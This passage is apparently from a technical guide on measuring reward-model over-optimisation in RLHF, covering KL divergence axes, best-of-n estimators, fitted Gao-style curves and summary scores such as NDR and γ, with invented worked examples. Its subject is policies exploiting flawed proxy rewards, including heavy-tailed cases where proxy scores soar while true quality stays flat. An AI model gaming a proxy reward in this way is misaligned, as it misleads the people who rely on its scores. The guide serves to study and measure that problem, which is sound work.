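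Some of that movement may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose the initial policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to settle on "Sure". This adds 0.69 nats of KL and changes nothing that a user cares about. Ten independent habits of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 sampling adds by selecting for reward. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

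KL works well as a measure of how far the policy has moved when the runs being compared use the same method. When Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same proxy, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. The larger policy had moved less after the same number of training steps, so plotting gold reward against steps would have made what was mostly a difference in speed look like a difference in over-optimisation.

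### Other choices of axis

**Proxy reward** is what the optimiser directly raises, and Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and PPO look much more alike when plotted against it. But it can't serve as a common axis for different proxies unless the experimenter has put them on one scale, and it can reverse the conclusion about a mitigation. In their runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL and left the gold reward the same. The penalty therefore looks harmless when gold reward is plotted against KL, but bad when it is plotted against proxy reward, because the policy needs a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score.

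**Training steps** take no extra work to record, but how far the policy moves in one step depends on the learning rate and batch size, so steps are only comparable between runs that share those settings. For best-of-n, the equivalent is n itself, which is exact and proportional to the sampling compute. Plotting n on a logarithmic scale avoids any doubt about the KL formula.

**Chi-squared divergence** has the strongest theoretical case. It is the ratio of the policy's probability to the initial policy's, minus 1, averaged over the policy's responses. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. A response that has become 150 times as likely contributes about 5 to the KL average and 149 to the chi-squared average. Chi-squared is therefore much more sensitive to responses that the initial policy would hardly ever write, which are the ones on which a proxy is least reliable.

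Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use it to guarantee a minimum gain in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the initial policy's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations on those responses. Then:

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared)]

Under the same idealisation as before, the chi-squared for best-of-n is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If the proxy is normally distributed and the correlation is 0.8, then at n = 10 the proxy gain is 1.54 standard deviations, chi-squared is 4.3, and the true gain must be at least 0.37. By n = 25, at a KL of only 2.3 nats, the lower bound on the true gain is negative. The true reward may well keep rising after that, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees a gain.

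Laidlaw and colleagues designed chi-squared as a training penalty and did not propose it as a plotting axis. In their RLHF experiment, the median true reward over five seeds was 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the initial policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. As an axis, chi-squared has the same weakness as whole-response k3, because rare, enormous ratios dominate the average. In the normal example with a KL of 5 nats, chi-squared is about 22,000, and an estimate from a few thousand responses would usually be far too low.

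For most experiments, whole-response KL remains the best main axis for comparing runs of a single method, with training steps or n reported alongside it. Comparisons between methods should also plot gold reward against proxy reward.

### A small KL with a very large proxy reward

The proxy can be unreliable even when the KL is small. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, some policies have a KL arbitrarily close to zero and an arbitrarily high proxy reward, but true quality no better than the initial policy's.

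Suppose the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t², for t above 1. Responses above 100,000 then occur once in ten billion draws. If a new policy produces them once in 10,000 draws and is otherwise unchanged, the average proxy reward rises by about 20, because these responses average 200,000. The KL is only 0.0013 nats and average true quality barely changes, because 9,999 responses in 10,000 are as before. Raising the threshold and lowering the new policy's chance of exceeding it in proportion keeps the gain at about 20 and brings the KL still closer to zero.

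On a plot, the proxy curve would rise steeply at the left-hand edge while the gold curve stayed flat. The experimenter would often miss this, because a sample of 2,000 responses has an 82% chance of containing none of the extreme ones. The measured KL, proxy reward and gold reward would then all look unchanged.

This can't happen with light-tailed errors, because the possible gain in proxy reward shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without bound. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate the independence assumption, which is consistent with the declines in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

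The evidence so far suggests that current reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require a KL of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for so much KL, which corresponds to an n of about 1.7 million in the best-of-n formula. They tested only two reward models, though, and the theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them.

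Bounding the proxy reward prevents the problem, because the limit of R_max × √(KL/2) then applies. If the proxy is unbounded, the experimenter should report both its highest scores and its average at each checkpoint. It is a warning sign if the maximum rises sharply while the KL barely changes.

### Describing the axis in a report

A report should state which reference model it measures KL divergence from, because training code may track several. PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, but the divergence from that version is a poor measure of the distance from the start. In runs that periodically reset the reference model, the KL from the current reference falls to zero at every reset. The axis should always show KL from the fixed initial policy, normally the model just before optimisation.

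KL varies between prompts, so it should be measured on the same prompts as the gold scores. If the axis shows d, the report should specify whether d is the square root of the average KL or the average of the square roots. For two prompts with KLs of 1 and 25 nats, the square root of the average is 3.6 and the average of the square roots is 3.0.

Temperature is a sampling setting that makes next-token probabilities more even as it rises. If responses are sampled at a temperature of 0.7 but the code computes their probabilities at 1, the KL estimate does not describe the distribution that produced them. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the manual page for one implementation of k3, the result is still non-negative when tokens come from a distribution other than the one being evaluated, but it estimates neither direction of the KL. Responses left over from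 an earlier stage of training cause the same problem. Reweighting can correct for it in principle, but Shah and colleagues warn that the weights become very noisy on long responses, so sampling new responses from each checkpoint is safer.

A length limit lowers the measured KL because tokens beyond the limit contribute nothing. At 0.05 nats per token, a policy that would write 600 tokens has a measured KL of 15 nats under a 300-token limit and 30 nats without one. The share of responses that reach the limit shows how much the limit affects the measurement.

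A caption can hold all of this, as in this invented example: "KL(policy ‖ supervised model before PPO), in nats per whole response; exact next-token KL summed over each response; 1,000 held-out prompts, two new responses per prompt; temperature 1 for sampling and scoring; limit of 512 tokens, reached by 3% of responses at the last checkpoint."

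## Running the sweep and fitting the curve

The points on an over-optimisation curve can come from best-of-n sampling at many values of n, from checkpoints along one training run, or from separate runs with different KL penalties. The choice affects how much readers can conclude from a fitted curve.

### Best-of-n from one pool of responses

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a project on answering questions with a web browser, gives an estimator for the best-of-n gold score that Gao and colleagues also use. The experimenter draws one pool of N responses per prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n. The estimator takes the response with the highest proxy score in every possible subset of n responses from the pool and averages the gold scores of these winners. This requires far fewer responses than drawing a new set of n for each measurement, which for best-of-100 gives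 only one gold score per 100 responses.

There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). The response at rank i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, this happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) subsets. So:

gold reward at n = sum over i from n to N of [C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × (gold score at rank i)

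The estimator is unbiased because every subset is itself a fair best-of-n draw. Putting proxy scores in place of gold scores gives the proxy curve. Here is an invented pool of four responses, whose gold scores in order of proxy rank are 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3:

| n | Weights on ranks 1 to 4 | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.40 |
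| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.30 |

For large pools the binomial coefficients overflow, so it is easier to start with the top response, whose weight is n/N, and multiply the weight at rank i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight at rank i − 1.

The pool size N should be several times the largest n, because the top response for each prompt has weight n/N. If N equals n, that one response decides the estimate for its prompt, and if N is ten times n, it counts for only a tenth. With a smaller pool, the right-hand end of the curve is the noisiest part. If the gold judge is expensive, the experimenter can save money at n = 100 and above by scoring only the top 5% of the pool, which carries more than 99% of the weight.

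All the points on a best-of-n curve come from the same responses, so their errors are correlated. If responses with similar proxy scores have independent scatter in their gold scores, the errors at n and 2n have a correlation of about 0.94 when n is large, and those at n and 10n about 0.57. The curve will therefore look smooth even when it is wrong. More prompts and larger response pools add information, but computing the curve at more values of n adds almost none.

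The estimator also can't correct an inaccurate gold score. Nakano and colleagues predicted human preference using a second reward model, trained on a separate split of the data. The predictions were good up to n = 64, but the researchers expected the predictions to become too high at large n, when the second model would be over-optimised too.

### Checkpoints and separate runs

Best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to reach large KL distances. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far.

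Saving checkpoints along a single PPO run covers larger distances with the least compute, but the checkpoints are not independent, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. If the policy starts producing a phrase that the proxy overrates at step 200, every later checkpoint may inherit it. With another seed, this might happen at step 600 or never. A curve that closely fits twenty checkpoints from one run may therefore miss the next run entirely, so adding a second seed is usually more useful than adding another twenty checkpoints.

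Separate runs with different KL coefficients avoid this inheritance if they also use different seeds, but each point requires a whole run. Their endpoints form a single curve only if the gold reward depends on the KL distance and not on the coefficient. That held in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, though they warn that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Experimenters can check this in their own runs by also plotting each run's intermediate checkpoints. If two runs have clearly different gold rewards at the same KL, they need separate curves.

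Points should be roughly evenly spaced in d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, roughly tripling n at each step comes close: n = 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 give d = 0.66, 1.18, 1.56, 1.90, 2.17 and 2.43. Fitting to every n from 1 to 1,000 would put 90% of the points beyond d = 1.9, and those points would dominate the fit. In PPO without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly quadratically with training steps, so checkpoints at equal intervals are already about evenly spaced in d. With a strong penalty, KL levels off and late checkpoints have nearly the same d.

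### The two standard formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward R with one formula for each optimiser:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted separately for each optimiser. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient, which many papers also call β. Both formulas assume that R is recentred to zero at the initial policy. Gao and colleagues use d, the square root of KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

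In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the loss from selecting for noise, and β mostly as the effect of unfamiliar responses. In the reinforcement-learning formula, α is the gold reward at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n:

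1. The slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/2β.
2. Substituting this into the formula gives a height of (α/2β) × (α − α/2) = α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning:

1. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so d = exp(α/β − 1).
2. At that point α − β log d equals β, so the height is βd.

In the 2022 preprint, the caption to Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted best-of-n peaks gives α/2β as the maximum gold score, but α/2β is the value of d at which the maximum occurs. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or an n of about 150), and its maximum is 1, not the 2 given by the caption's formula.

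The position of the reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL of 20 nats. Raising β by 10% moves it to 13 nats, whereas the same change lowers the KL at a best-of-n peak by only 17%. Errors in α and β partly cancel in a real fit, so a report should calculate the peak's uncertainty directly rather than infer it from separate error bars on the coefficients.

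Both formulas are linear in α and β, so ordinary least squares without an intercept will fit them. Dividing by d gives R/d = α − βd for best-of-n and R/d = α − β log d for reinforcement learning, so a quick visual check is to plot R/d against d or log d respectively. The points should fall on a straight line, although those with small d will scatter widely because dividing by d amplifies the noise in R.

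The formulas also show how far past the peak a sweep has to go. If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the gold reward as a fraction of its peak value is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning.

| Distance relative to the peak | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 100% | 89% | 61% |

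At one and a half times the peak distance, a reinforcement-learning run has lost only 11% of its peak gain, which noise can easily hide. The gold reward falls faster under best-of-n, but measuring the fall takes many more samples. If the peak is at n = 100, a 25% fall requires an n of about 9,000. A sweep should continue until the fall is clearly larger than the noise in the points. If the budget runs out first, researchers can report that the gold reward had stopped rising, but not that it had begun to fall.

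### Testing the formulas beyond the fitted data

The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is a prediction made in advance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the gold scores followed the predicted curves closely enough that they considered the formula validated. They show the agreement in a plot but give no error figure. Although n increased sixtyfold, d increased by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

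They also tested the reinforcement-learning formula by fitting its coefficients only to the low-KL points and comparing its predictions with the high-KL points. This is a weaker test, because they had not chosen the formula before collecting the high-KL data, and those data may have influenced the choice.

The fitted coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could be held constant across all proxy sizes, with only β varying. These trends make it possible to predict the peak for a proxy of a new size. The trends were less clean when the amount of preference data varied.

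The reinforcement-learning formula fails near the origin. Its slope, α − β − β log d, grows without limit as d approaches zero, which would mean that the first tiny step of training improves the policy at an infinite rate. Gao and colleagues tried two replacements:

- **d(α − β log(1 + d))** has a finite slope at the origin, but it extrapolated substantially worse.
- **d(α − βd^γ)** also has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient. The best fits had a small γ, and in that case the formula is close to the logarithmic one anyway.

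So the formula describes the middle and later parts of a run, and it is unsuitable for estimating how quickly the gold reward rises at first.

The flaw affects one of Gao and colleagues' own applications of the formula. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the formula predicts a gold reward of d(α − β log d + β log k). This prediction grows without limit as k increases, because each round starts again on the infinitely steep part of the curve. They accept that this can hold only up to some number of rounds, and that the formula should fail below some minimum distance.

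They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Its curve looks almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted badly because the best-of-n scores curve slightly. The gold formulas gave proxy predictions that were systematically too low at high KL. The proxy curve is therefore best shown as measured points joined by lines, and any summary score based on a fitted proxy curve will include the fit's errors.

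### Curves for direct alignment methods

Direct alignment methods such as DPO have no separate reward model, and therefore no independent proxy reward to plot, so the usual definition of over-optimisation doesn't strictly apply. The experimenter can still plot the gold score against KL and see whether the score falls as KL increases.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, did this for three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the initial policy, but with different loss functions. The experiments used 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. For each method and size, they trained one model at each of seven KL coefficients for one pass through the data (an epoch),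 63 runs in total, and also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints per run. The gold score was the share of the model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the one in the dataset.

The win rate rose and then fell for all three methods as the KL increased. The 1B model moved furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. In runs with a weak KL constraint, the best win rate often came after only a quarter of the epoch. The exact position of such a peak is uncertain because, with four checkpoints spread over the epoch, it is based on about one measurement. A smaller set of runs, which used DPO and SLiC to train a Gemma model on a dialogue dataset, showed a similar pattern. Penalising length did not remove the decline in the 2.8B model.

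Rafailov and colleagues say the decline occurs because preference pairs contain no information about responses outside the dataset. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is at its minimum whether the policy splits its probability equally between A and B or always gives the third response, which nobody has rated.

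They fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to the win rates, and its root-mean-square error (RMSE, the typical distance between the points and the curve) was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The result is therefore good evidence for using d as the axis, but it doesn't support including the logarithm. They don't report the RMSE values. Each win rate comes from 256 prompts, so it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. They ran only one seed per configuration and say they used the compute to cover more configurations instead.

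The formula as printed also suits win rates poorly, because it gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, but the initial policy will win some comparisons. Subtracting the initial policy's win rate from every point before fitting, or adding an intercept, would solve this.

Nguyen and colleagues later drew similar curves to test a modification of DPO. Their method weights each training pair by how much more or less probable its two responses have become since training began, and limits extreme weights. On Reddit summaries, they used three KL coefficients, three seeds and an 8B gold reward model that agreed with held-out preference labels 75.2% of the time. With the weakest coefficient, most existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The modified method settled at a d of about 5.5 and did not decline.

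The comparison between methods in that experiment is more convincing than the fitted curves. The plot shows results after two epochs, so three coefficients give only three groups of points for each method. A curve with two free parameters will pass close to almost any three groups, and the paper reports no fit error. The axis may also be wrong. The paper cites Schulman's k3 estimator, but the formula in its appendix has one probability ratio upside down, so it would estimate the KL plus the chi-squared divergence. A d of 5.5 should mean 30 nats, but for two normal distributions with equal variance, the printed formula would give that reading at a true KL of only 1.7 nats. Checking the released code would show whether this is just a misprint.

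### Reporting a fit, or leaving it out

A small fit error does not show that a formula has the right shape. Suppose an experiment measures gold rewards of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 at d = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which looks like a plateau. Fitting both formulas by least squares gives:

| | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | RMSE | Prediction at d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | |
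| d(α − βd) | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| d(α − β log d) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Both errors are small, and both curves peak before d = 4 because the formulas always produce a peak when α and β are positive. But one curve predicts that most of the gain is gone by d = 6, while the other predicts that most of it remains. A reader who saw only the fitted line would think the data showed a decline.

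Fit error is clearest when reported as RMSE in units of gold reward, next to the standard error of a typical point. If the RMSE is far above that standard error, the fitted curve has the wrong shape. R² is less useful here because, for a fit without an intercept, many statistics packages measure variation from zero instead of from the mean. In the example above, this raises the R² of the best-of-n formula from 0.96 to 0.999.

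To test extrapolation, the experimenter should choose a cut-off before looking at the later points, fit only the points below it, and report the RMSE on those above. The held-out points have to be at the far end of the curve or come from a separate run. Holding out random checkpoints from the middle of a run is a weak test, because their values can nearly be read off from the checkpoints on either side. It helps to report the same error for a flat line drawn from the last fitted point, since a formula whose error is no lower has not predicted the decline. The report should also list any excluded runs, as Gao and colleagues did when they dropped two very small proxies that had near-chance accuracy and did not follow the trend.

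Raw points without a fit are better when there are fewer than about six distinct distances, when the sweep stops before a clear decline, or when the points show a plateau or a recovery. They are also enough when the aim is only to show which of two methods has the higher gold reward over a range that both have covered. A fit is worth adding when the aim is to locate a peak between measured points, compare coefficients across proxy sizes or predict a longer run. The plot should still show the measured points, with points from the same run joined or marked in the same colour, and the fitted line should be dashed beyond the data.

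## Reducing a curve to one number

Ranking reward models requires one number per model, and there are at least seven common ways to get that number from an over-optimisation curve. These methods measure different things, and they can rank the same two curves in opposite orders.

In this section's invented example, an experimenter tests two reward models, A and B, on the same initial policy. The gain in gold reward over the initial policy is d(1 − 0.25d) with A and d(0.8 − 0.16d) with B, where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

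| KL (nats) | 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Gold reward with A | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Gold reward with B | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Both curves peak at 1.00, but A peaks sooner and then falls faster. The curves cross at a KL of 4.9. The proxy reward, on the same scale as the gold reward, is 1.1d in both cases.

### Final score, best score and score at a fixed KL

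The **final score** is the gold reward at the last point of the run. It suits a developer who optimises for a fixed amount and ships the result. But the ranking depends on where the runs end. A leads by 1.00 to 0.96 if both runs stop at a KL of 4, and B leads by 0.96 to 0.75 if they stop at 9. PPO runs of equal length often end at different KLs, so their final scores may come from different parts of their curves.

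A short sweep can miss the decline. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, run best-of-n on questions with checkable answers and stop at n = 32, or 2.5 nats. At that point A and B would both still be rising, with A at 0.96 and B at 0.86. Many of their reward models did get worse within that range on a set of coding problems, so a short sweep can still catch the worst cases.

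The **best score** is the highest gold reward in the sweep. It measures how good a policy the reward model can produce if the developer can find the peak. A and B tie at 1.00, and the score does not show how much gold reward a developer loses by missing the peak. Frick and colleagues describe it as "relatively agnostic to over-optimization" and report the final score next to it. If the highest value is also the last one, the true peak may lie beyond the sweep. The maximum of several noisy points also tends to be too high.

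Subtracting the best score from the final score gives the size of the decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) rescale rewards so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, and call the resulting difference the normalised drop height. Nobody knows those two limits for a language model, so the drop has to stay in units of gold reward. At a KL of 9, the drop is −0.25 for A and −0.04 for B. A drop of zero can mean that the reward model is robust, that it is useless and the gold reward never rose, or that the run stopped too early.

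The **score at a fixed KL** compares reward models at the same distance. It shows which is better for a given optimisation budget, but not how they compare at other budgets. A leads by 0.75 to 0.64 at a KL of 1 but trails by 0.75 to 0.96 at a KL of 9. Scores at small budgets can be misleading more generally. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) computes curves for proxies that are wrong in different parts of the reward range. Proxies that misjudge the best responses can look acceptable at a small KL, but their win rate collapses as the KL grows.

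A fixed-KL score also requires everyone to compute KL the same way. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* uses base-2 logarithms in the best-of-n formula. For the paper's n of 1,280, this gives 9.3, whereas natural logarithms give 6.2 nats. A reader who mistook 9.3 for nats would compare the result with another paper's best-of-30,000 result.

The experimenter should choose the KL budget before seeing the curves, and report a second score at a much larger KL. PPO checkpoints rarely fall exactly on the chosen KL, so the experimenter should state whether the score comes from the nearest checkpoint or from interpolation between two.

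### Where the peak lies

The peak location is the KL, n or training step with the highest gold reward. For curves of this form it is d = α/(2β), which gives a KL of 4 (n of about 150) for A and 6.25 (n of about 1,400) for B. A developer can use the peak location to decide when to stop, but it doesn't measure how good the policy is at that point. A later peak is not better in itself, because it may only mean that the reward model improves the policy slowly.

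The exact location of the peak can also suggest more precision than a developer needs when choosing where to stop. A stays within 5% of its peak from a KL of 2.4 to 6.0, and B from 3.8 to 9.4, so a developer who stops anywhere between 3.8 and 6.0 (an n of roughly 120 to 1,100) loses at most 5% with either reward model. This interval is more useful than the peak alone, and noise in the gold scores affects it less than the peak's position.

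### The gap between proxy and gold

The proxy–gold gap is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in gold reward at the same point. It measures how much the proxy overstates the improvement, which matters to a developer who can see only proxy scores during training. At a KL of 9, the gap is 2.55 for A and 2.34 for B.

The gap does not show whether the policy is getting better or worse. With A, it grows from 0.35 at a KL of 1 to 1.20 at a KL of 4, while the gold reward rises to its peak over the same range. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* makes a related criticism of common reward-model metrics, which treat every deviation from the true reward as harmful even though different errors affect optimisation differently.

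Measuring the gap also requires both rewards to be on the same scale, and in some published plots they are not. Aouad and colleagues divide the gold rewards by one fixed standard deviation, but divide each proxy's rewards by that proxy's own standard deviation. Their gold peaks are comparable across proxies, but the vertical distance between a proxy line and a gold line does not measure over-optimisation.

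*Better Call Reward* tries to solve the scale problem within its gap score, which it calls the Regret Gap:

Regret Gap = proxy gain − c × gold gain

The constant c is the covariance of the smoothed proxy and true rewards, divided by the variance of the true reward, over the first 10% of training. This assumes the two rewards move together in that period. If the proxy reward instead rises steadily by 0.3 while the true reward falls steadily by 0.2, c is −1.5, and any later fall in the true reward makes the Regret Gap smaller. Fitting the scale on responses from the initial policy, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

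The same paper also tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. The correlation shows the direction of the change but not its size. From a KL of 6.25 to 9, the correlation between the two average rewards would be close to −1 for both A and B, although true reward falls by 0.19 for A and only 0.04 for B.

### The normalised drop ratio

A low gold reward can mean a bad proxy or a policy with little room to improve. The normalised drop ratio (NDR) from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* separates the two by adding a second run that optimises the gold reward directly:

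NDR = gold gain from optimising the proxy / gold gain from optimising the gold reward

A value of 1 means that the proxy did as well as the gold reward itself, 0 means no gain, and a negative value means that the policy ended up worse than it started. Despite the word "drop", higher is better. (One sentence in the paper lists the two policies in the reverse order, which would turn the ratio upside down.)

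For simplicity, suppose that optimising the gold reward directly gives a gain of 1.1d, the same line as the proxy reward. At a KL of 4, the NDR is 0.45 for A and 0.44 for B. At a KL of 9, it is 0.23 for A and 0.29 for B. The NDR therefore depends on where the runs end, as the final score does.

The paper offers the NDR as a computable stand-in for regret, which compares the policy with the best possible policy within the same KL. Nobody can find that best policy, and KL is hard to control during training, so the paper gives the run against reward model A and the gold run the same hyperparameters. This works well for best-of-n, where the same n gives nearly the same KL, but two PPO runs may end at very different KLs. If the run against A reaches d = 3 and the gold run reaches d = 2, the NDR is 0.75/2.2, or 0.34. Neither comparison at equal KL gives that value. The paper found more extreme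 NDR values under PPO than under best-of-n. Unequal KL could contribute to this, as could a small denominator when the gold run gains little.

The NDR can be low even when the gold reward never falls. For example, the noisy proxy described earlier has independent noise with the same variance as the gold reward. Under best-of-n with this proxy, the gold reward keeps rising as n increases, but the NDR is 0.71 at every n.

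The denominator requires a gold reward that the experimenter can optimise, which rules out human raters. In best-of-n, it also requires gold scores for every response in the pool, not just the winners. The paper drew 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts and scored them with ten reward models, producing about 35 million scores. With PPO, the denominator requires one extra training run for each gold reward.

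### The degree of over-optimisation, γ

The scores so far use one or two points on the curve. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, use the whole curve. They work on mathematics problems, with either a strong reward model or the correctness of the answer as the gold reward, and proceed as follows:

1. The policy writes 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems.
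2. The reward model under test picks its highest-scoring response, for increasing values of n.
3. They plot the average gold reward of the picks against d.
4. They fit the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), to get a "gold" curve f and a "proxy" curve g.
5. They divide the area between the two curves by the area under the gold curve:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Here x is the distance d, and k is the upper limit of the sweep. A γ of zero means the curves coincide, and lower is better. The name can be confusing because *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, the similarly titled paper behind the NDR, uses "degree of overoptimization" for the gold reward divided by the proxy reward, where higher is better.

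The definition doesn't specify what g is. The procedure records only gold rewards, which suggests that f is the gold reward when the gold model does the picking and g is the gold reward when the proxy does. The published values fit this reading. The weakest reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, has a γ of 0.99 with one of the two policies. If picking with it gains almost nothing, g is close to zero and γ is close to 1, as observed. If g were instead the proxy's own scores, which is the more obvious reading, f would be close to zero and γ would be enormous.

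The upper limit decides the ranking of A and B on either reading:

| | A, k = 3 | B, k = 3 | A, k = 4 | B, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g is the proxy's own score | 1.20 | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| g is the gold reward of the proxy's picks | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The ranking of curves A and B depends on where the integral stops. A ranks higher if the integral stops at d = 3, and B ranks higher if it stops at d = 4. The order switches at d = 3.3, a KL of 11.

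The paper makes this limit ambiguous by describing k as the largest KL divergence, although the horizontal axis is the square root of KL divergence. At n = 1,024 the KL divergence is 5.93 nats and its square root is 2.44. On the second reading, integrating to 2.44 gives 0.46 for A and 0.51 for B. Integrating to 5.93 gives 0.99 for A and 0.85 for B, because it extends both fitted curves far beyond the data, to a point where A's curve is at −2.9. Anyone reusing γ should set k to the largest d in the sweep and state its value.

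On the first reading, γ also depends on the scale of the proxy. At k = 3, shrinking B's proxy scores by 10% lowers its γ from 1.29 to 1.06, which puts it ahead of A. The second reading avoids this problem because both curves show gold rewards.

γ also does not isolate over-optimisation. For example, a third reward model, C, could have a gold reward of d/3, which never falls. Up to d = 4, the area under C's curve equals the area under A's, so the two have the same γ on both readings. But at d = 4 the gold reward is 1.33 with C and zero with A. When the reward models in a comparison share one reference line, and no curve crosses it, γ ranks them by their average gold reward over the sweep. That average is easier to explain and requires neither the reference line nor a fitted formula.

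Averages over a sweep also depend on how the experimenter weights the axis. γ gives equal weight to equal steps in d. A similar score from Frick and colleagues averages over every n from 1 to 32. For right-or-wrong answers, it is the share of cases in which the reward model picked a wrong response although a right one was available. Half of the score's weight falls on n = 17 to 32, which covers only the last 14% of the range in d.

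Kim and colleagues report that measuring γ takes over 500,000 inferences for each reward model, which matches 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems. They therefore look for benchmarks that predict γ with less computation, and advise using γ to check benchmarks rather than as a target to maximise.

Their results also show why a report should release the curves behind γ. For their Llama policy, γ with correctness as the gold reward is 1.76 times γ with the gold reward model for 12 of the 13 other reward models. Separate measurements would be unlikely to give such a constant ratio, so the two sets of γ values may share part of their calculation. Readers could determine this from the plotted points, but not from the γ values alone.

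### The case for a single number

Kim and colleagues introduced γ because they wanted to know what predicts over-optimisation across 14 reward models, and correlations are hard to calculate from curves. Anyone who publishes a leaderboard or automates a hyperparameter search also needs a single number. Choosing the score in advance also stops experimenters from picking out the part of the plot where their favoured method looks best.

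Karwowski and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of number may not matter much. They designed five measures of a fall in true reward. One was the height of the drop, three used the areas, correlations or slopes on either side of the peak, and one used the distance from a run that optimised the true reward. The five were highly correlated across 40,000 small simulated environments, such as grid mazes, so the team used the simplest, the drop height.

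This result applies only partly to language models. All five measures are meant to capture a sudden fall after a peak, whereas the scores in this section measure different things. The comparison also left out runs in which the fall came early. Most importantly, optimisation in those environments runs on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full optimisation of the proxy, so every run has the same natural end point. KL divergence has no natural end point, and the choice of end point reverses the ranking of A and B.

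### Which number to report

The choice should follow from the decision that the reader has to make.

| Question | Number | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which reward model is best for a fixed budget? | Gold reward at that KL or n | The same score at a much larger budget |
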